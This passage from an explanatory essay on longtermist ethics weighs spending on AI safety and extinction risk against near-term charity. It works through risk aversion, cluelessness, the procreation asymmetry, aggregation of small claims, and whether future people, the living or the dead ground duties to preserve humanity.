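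Charity raises the same problem. If $1 billion cuts the risk of a catastrophe by one in 100,000, a $10,000 donation cuts it by about one in 10 billion. If 100,000 donors each ignored a chance that small, together they would miss an opportunity that society would consider worth taking. Greaves and MacAskill point out that people already protect themselves against risks smaller than one in 100,000. Driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks wearing a seat belt on that drive is fanatical.

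This defends the government's $1 billion programme, provided the programme cuts the risk by one in 100,000, but not every figure in Greaves and MacAskill's table. The estimate of 10²⁴ future lives depends on a second probability, that humanity will become enormously large, and a threshold could exclude that probability too. With 10¹⁴ future lives, their argument for AI safety doesn't depend on space settlement or conscious computer programs, but it still depends on humanity having a good chance of lasting a very long time.

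### Risk aversion

Another alternative is to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill think this strengthens their case, since preventing extinction insures against disaster. Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that it can instead reverse the verdict on preventing extinction. His argument depends on the possibility of futures worse than extinction. If humanity survives, it may create vast happiness or vast misery, so making survival more likely also makes the worst outcome more likely.

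In a simplified version with invented figures, extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 90% chance of leading to a good future worth 1 and a 10% chance of leading to a terrible one worth −8. The expected value of survival is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so raising its probability is good by the usual rule.

A risk-averse person can start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Squaring shrinks small probabilities more than large ones, so she gives less weight to the best outcomes. If the chance of survival is 80%, there is a 92% chance of avoiding the terrible future and a 72% chance of the good one. The value is

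−8 + 0.92² × 8 + 0.72² × 1 ≈ −0.710.

If the chance of survival rises to 81%, those probabilities become 91.9% and 72.9%. The risk-averse value falls to about −0.712, while the expected value rises from 0.080 to 0.081. So the increase in survival is good on the usual rule but bad on the risk-averse one.

The reversal depends on how likely the terrible futures are, how bad they would be and how risk-averse we are, and nobody knows the first two. If the terrible future were worth −5 instead of −8, this risk-averse person would also favour survival. If no future were worse than extinction, Greaves and MacAskill would be right that risk aversion favours preventing it. Pettigrew's conclusion could make hastening extinction look better than preventing it. Anyone who finds that monstrous has a reason to reject strong risk aversion, or to reject judging such choices only by the value of their outcomes.

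Donors may be averse to a different risk, which is that their own money will achieve nothing. This aversion favours bed nets, because a donation to reduce extinction risk will almost certainly make no difference. But it puts the donor's own record ahead of the people she wants to help. Even if two programmes left the world with exactly the same prospects, she would choose the one that let her feel sure of having done something.

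People also dislike gambles with unknown odds. Greaves and MacAskill reply that adding such a gamble can reduce overall uncertainty. Suppose someone will win $100 if a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls is red. She can add a bet that pays $100 on black, either on the same draw or on a draw from a second urn that is half red and half black. Betting on the same draw is safer, even though its odds are unknown, because she then wins $100 whichever colour is drawn. In the same way, a safety programme with uncertain effects can make the world's future less uncertain.

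### Cluelessness

All these calculations assume we know at least whether an action will help or harm. But its unforeseen effects may be so large that we don't know even that, a problem called cluelessness. Driving to the shops can change which people meet and which children are born, and centuries later one of their descendants might start a war or prevent one. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects cancel out in expectation, since we have no more reason to expect the drive to cause a war than to prevent one.

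It is harder to justify assuming that good and bad effects cancel out when we have reasons to expect both. For example, an AI safety programme could make AI safer, or it could make companies confident enough to build it sooner. We can't say that the two effects are equally likely, and we may have no good way to weigh them.

There may also be considerations that nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future and might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without considering the value of science. Thorstad thinks we may be in a similar position. If leading estimates left out three factors that can change the answer by orders of magnitude, they probably left out others. This is also a reason to distrust his corrected figures, because a missing factor could raise the value of preventing extinction as easily as lower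 it.

Bed nets also have uncertain effects on the far future. The children they save grow up, work, have families and affect their countries' politics. The economic growth that follows might make humanity more or less safe. If 10¹⁸ future lives are at stake, changing the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁸ matters as much as saving one life. Nobody can rule out that $4,000 of bed nets changes the risk by more than that, in either direction. Greaves and MacAskill leave these effects out of their comparison. They allow that bed nets could turn out to be the best way to help the far future, but they think this unlikely.

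A sure benefit today is also partly a gamble, because its distant effects are as yet unknown, like those of the option that is unlikely to bring any benefit. On a person-affecting view, bed nets keep most of their advantage, because we can observe many of their effects on people alive now and needn't count the effects on later generations.

Some philosophers respond to cluelessness by using a range of probabilities instead of a single one. They call one option better than another only if it is better under every probability in the range. Funding bed nets could then be neither better nor worse than funding AI safety, nor equally good. Suppose there are 10¹⁴ future lives, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk. AI safety then saves only 0.001 lives per $100, far fewer than bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable,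 and the surveys of AI researchers support them on the size of the risk. But there is no comparable evidence about how much of the risk $1 billion would remove, so a sceptic has most room to disagree with them about that.

Society could also pay to become less clueless. Greaves and MacAskill suggest funding research into which programmes work, or investing in a fund that would pay out when a good opportunity appears. They argue that longtermism fails on tractability only if nothing we could do now, or discover later, would improve the far future in expectation. That would be hard for a sceptic to show. But a fund can't help with a catastrophe that comes before it pays out, and its later managers might misuse the money. Greaves and MacAskill treat a 2% yearly chance of misuse as pessimistic, and at that rate a fund would have about a 13% chance of lasting a century without it.

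## What may present people be asked to give up for people who may never exist?

Even if the expected value calculation favours spending on the far future, present people may not be obliged to make that sacrifice. In a 2021 review of *The Precipice* for The New York Review of Books, Jim Holt asked why the living should make sacrifices for people who will exist only if those sacrifices are made. He warned that giving the future its full weight could turn us into its "moral slaves".

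We are not always required to do what would be best. The world might be better if you gave a kidney to a stranger, but few people think you have to. Greaves and MacAskill try to get from what is best to what is required by using what Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, calls the Stakes Principle. Under this principle, the usual limits on what morality requires of us no longer apply when enough is at stake. Lying is wrong, for example, but not if a lie to a murderer saves ten people. If the far future nearly always has enormous value, those limits will rarely apply when it is at stake.

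### If nobody is born, who loses?

Many people accept what philosophers call the procreation asymmetry. It holds that a couple would do wrong by having a child they know would live in constant agony, but do nothing wrong by not having a child they know would be happy. The usual explanation is that the child in agony would have a complaint against them, while a child they never have doesn't exist to complain.

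If everyone now alive decided not to have children, and nobody minded growing old in an emptying world, humanity would end in about a century. On this explanation, its end would wrong nobody. A pandemic that killed everyone would wrong 8 billion people, but not the 10¹⁶ who might have followed them. The case for preventing the pandemic would then be the same as on a person-affecting view.

Taken strictly, the asymmetry has the even stranger implication that humanity has a reason to die out if any future people would be miserable. In a future with 10 billion people, 1% of them miserable, those 100 million lives would count against creating that future and the 9.9 billion happy ones would count for nothing. Defenders of the asymmetry can say that happy lives make up for miserable ones but give us no reason to create more people. They then have to explain how happiness can do one without the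 other.

### The non-identity problem

The main reply to the asymmetry's usual explanation starts from the fact that if your parents had conceived a child a month later, they would have had a different child. Suppose a government uses up a resource that it could have conserved. People are richer for a century, but those alive in 2300 have harder lives that are still worth living. The policy has changed who met whom and when they had children, so almost none of the people alive in 2300 would have existed if the government had conserved the resource. They can't complain that the policy made them worse off.

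This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. If an act is wrong only when it leaves someone worse off than they would have been, the government did nothing wrong, which is hard to believe. So some moral reasons seem not to depend on harm to any particular person. In that case, we can't dismiss the loss of the future just because extinction would leave no unborn person worse off.

This undermines the usual explanation of the asymmetry more than the asymmetry itself. Our duty to future people could be like the duty to keep promises: we should keep the ones we make, but we have no reason to make more just to keep them. The podcast The Minefield quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, who argued that future people can have rights even though we don't know who they will be. That gives us a duty to leave them a liveable planet, but gives no one a right to be born.

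### Do tiny claims add up?

Future people's claims on us may be weak even if they are as real as anyone else's. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, sets the non-identity problem aside and asks us to imagine a philanthropist who can pay for one of two things:

- an operation for ten patients, who will certainly die without it and almost certainly survive with it
- AI safety research that halves a one in a million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country.

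The research saves 50 lives in expectation (100 million × 0.0000005), five times as many as the operation. But it improves each person's chance of survival by only one in two million. Curran argues that anyone sceptical about adding up small claims should favour the patients.

To support this scepticism, she describes a driverless train about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but that would make the passengers late. It seems the bystander should stop the train however many passengers there are, even though enough short delays would outweigh a death if we added them up. No passenger suffers the sum of the delays, so none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as the man's.

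However, a view that never added up claims would have us save one person from death rather than ten from paralysis. Partially aggregative views avoid this by adding up only claims of comparable strength. Curran uses Alex Voorhoeve's test of comparability, under which a weaker claim counts against a stronger one only if a person could reasonably refuse to give it up for the other person's sake. Nobody has to accept paralysis to save a stranger, so paralysis counts against death. But a person should cross the road to help a choking child despite the tiny risk of being hit, so a tiny risk of death doesn't count against a near-certain one.

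It can also matter whether the risks are independent. If each of the 100 million people faced a separate one in a million risk, about 100 would die without the research and 50 with it. The philanthropist could then tell the ten patients that he had let them die to save fifty others. But a single catastrophe would kill either all of them or none, so he can be almost certain that his research will save no one. The table shows whom we should help on each view.

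| How claims count | One man's life or many delays | Ten patients or separate risks | Ten patients or one shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims add up | The passengers, if there are enough | The 100 million | The 100 million |
| Comparable claims add up, judged by each person's prospects | The man | The patients | The patients |
| Comparable claims add up, judged by the deaths we expect | The man | The 100 million | The patients |

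Heikkinen prefers to judge by each person's prospects, and supports this with a case adapted from the philosopher Johann Frick. Two vaccination programmes would each leave 10,000 of a million children dead. One gives every child a 1% risk of death, while the other is certain to kill 10,000 children who carry a known gene. Most people would choose the programme that spreads the risk, but the two are equally bad if only the number of deaths matters.

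He also thinks preventing extinction is an especially weak case for adding up claims. Preventing extinction mainly allows people to come into existence, and even if existing benefits them, he finds it plausible that they gain less than someone who escapes extreme poverty. The benefit to each person is therefore moderate as well as very unlikely.

### What about ordinary policies?

People are sometimes obliged to do things that may benefit each of many others only very slightly. Greaves and MacAskill give the examples of voting, cutting carbon emissions and fighting in the Second World War. Heikkinen replies that partially aggregative views ignore small claims only when those claims compete with much larger ones. On such a view, you may have a duty to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die.

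That works for voters, but not for treasuries, because money spent on prevention could almost always pay for somebody's treatment. Suppose a flood barrier would reduce the risk of drowning for each of a city's million inhabitants from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, saving 100 lives in expectation. If a one in 10,000 risk is too small to count against near-certain death, the government should spend the money on a single patient instead. Ruling out flood barriers would be a serious defect in any theory, but Curran accepts that her argument very plausibly rules out many existing measures against natural disasters. She suspects that no consistent theory can both have us save the man from the train and permit us to guard against catastrophes.

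One way to avoid that result is to decide which claims are comparable before considering their probability. One death is comparable with another, so the claims of all 100 million people would count and together outweigh those of the ten patients. Curran objects with the example of a new flight path that saves many travellers time but creates a minute risk of a plane falling on an island's only inhabitant. Delays are never comparable with death, so this method would forbid the flight path however small the risk.

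Like a threshold for ignoring small probabilities, her own test gives different results depending on how we group our choices. A thousand programmes that each cut everyone's risk of death by one in 100,000 would together cut it by one percentage point. We wouldn't blame someone for refusing to run a 1% risk of death to save a stranger, so the claims behind the whole package would count even though the claims behind each programme would not.

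Very large stakes are also a problem. Heikkinen notes that Frick treats the strongest individual claim as only part of what makes an act right, since otherwise we would have to let any number of unidentified people die to save one identified victim. Heikkinen therefore assumes that AI research does more good in expectation than giving cash to poor families, but not overwhelmingly more. Strong longtermists would reject that assumption. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of future lives, AI safety saves 4,000 times as many lives per dollar as bed nets. Scepticism about small claims is a good reason not to treat that ratio as decisive, but it doesn't justify ignoring the ratio.

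### Could longtermism excuse harm?

If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, a calculation with no other limits would justify killing a million people to cut extinction risk by one in a million. The philosopher Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) argues that such reasoning could justify almost any means, and that even longtermists who oppose violence offer few safeguards against it. Émile Torres, who once defended longtermism, calls it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" in *Against longtermism*. In Salon (2022), Torres distinguishes a radical form of the view from the moderate one in MacAskill's popular book.

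Longtermists can answer that people have rights, and that nobody may kill a million people for a better expected outcome. But this answer is hard to reconcile with the Stakes Principle. If moral limits can be overridden whenever enough is at stake, and enough is always at stake in the far future, then rights can be overridden too. A longtermist could restrict the principle to cases where the benefit is nearly certain, as when a lie saves ten people from a murderer. That would protect rights but weaken the argument that we must pay for safety programmes with a one in 100,000 chance of success. It would leave a duty to make moderate sacrifices, much like our duty to strangers abroad.

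Rights against harm don't answer the objection that longtermism neglects people alive today. Crary objects that Ord and MacAskill treat climate change as less urgent than AI and engineered pathogens because it is less likely to end humanity, although it is already killing people and driving them from their homes. The damage falls most heavily on groups that past injustice made vulnerable. If rich countries caused the damage, they owe those groups a remedy even if the money would do more good elsewhere, just as a borrower would still have to repay a loan. This objection seems stronger than the one about atrocities, because it applies even to longtermists who would never consider violence.

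Long-run reasoning can also change who gets help today. Crary cites a passage in Beckstead's 2013 thesis where he argues that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future, because people there are generally more innovative and productive. Beckstead later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first.

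### Why successors matter to the living

Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them. That could matter for reasons other than the number of future lives.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how you would feel if you knew you would live a long life but the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your death. Many projects would seem pointless. A scientist might abandon a cancer treatment that needed another fifty years of work, and a novelist might stop writing. Scheffler concludes that much of what we value depends on other people living after us.

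This gives present people a reason of their own to prevent extinction, but a limited one. Suppose that having no successors would take away a fifth of the value of everyone's remaining forty years. For 8 billion people, that loss is equivalent to 64 billion years of life. Cutting the risk by one in 100,000 would then be worth 640,000 years, on top of the 3.2 million years saved by preventing present deaths. Saving 200,000 people from malaria and hunger, at sixty years each, would still be worth more, at 12 million years.

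Scheffler's reason doesn't require a very long future. People know that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, yet hardly anyone gives up work because of it. A few centuries of successors may be enough for most projects. The future must also be tolerably good, since a cancer researcher would take little comfort in successors who lived as slaves.

### The value of humanity itself

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, or has "final value", and the right response to that value is to sustain humanity. We might similarly want to preserve a language or a species without wanting as many speakers or animals as possible.

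On this view, someone can accept that adding happy people doesn't make the world better and still think extinction would be a terrible loss. A population of one billion could continue humanity as well as ten billion could. A refuge for 10,000 people might preserve most of what matters on this view, even though it would save few of the people now alive.

It is harder to say how much we should sacrifice, because there is no obvious way to weigh final value against lives. Most people would pay to restore a cathedral but wouldn't let a village starve to do it. Humanity is surely worth more than a cathedral, so substantial spending seems reasonable. But humanity's final value doesn't grow with every extra life, so it can't justify unlimited sacrifices for tiny cuts in risk. It also doesn't follow that anyone must have children to keep humanity going, though governments might have a reason to make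 raising them easier.

On this view, a longer future may be better, but one that lasts a million times as long needn't be a million times better. Whether the future must be good depends on what "humanity" means. *‘Humanity’* notes that Frick leaves open what humanity's survival would consist in, and that many definitions of humanity already include some of the reasons for valuing it. If humanity is just a biological species, it could survive in permanent misery, but if it includes reason, art and moral concern, a bad enough dystopia would end it even if nobody died.

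### What we owe the dead

Ord's idea of a partnership between generations also includes past generations. We inherited medicines, languages and laws from people to whom we can give nothing in return, and many of them worked on things they knew they wouldn't live to finish. If we carelessly let it all end, we could be failing them. Heikkinen mentions that a duty to preserve humanity's cultural achievements could support something like longtermism even if the far future didn't contain most of the value.

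We keep promises to dying friends and carry out wills, which suggests that death doesn't cancel every obligation. Some people still doubt that we can owe the dead anything, since nothing we do can make them suffer. Obligations to the dead also have limits. An heir should look after the family house, but she needn't let her children go hungry to repair the roof. We are also right to refuse the dead many things they wanted, including obedience to their religions and kings.

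Duties to the past therefore support care and moderate expense, but not the sacrifice of living people. They don't depend on how long the future will be, because a generation that recklessly ended humanity would waste what it inherited whether humanity would otherwise have lasted another thousand years or another billion. Survival alone wouldn't fulfil these duties, since a regime that burned the libraries and rewrote history would betray the dead even if its subjects had descendants for a million years.
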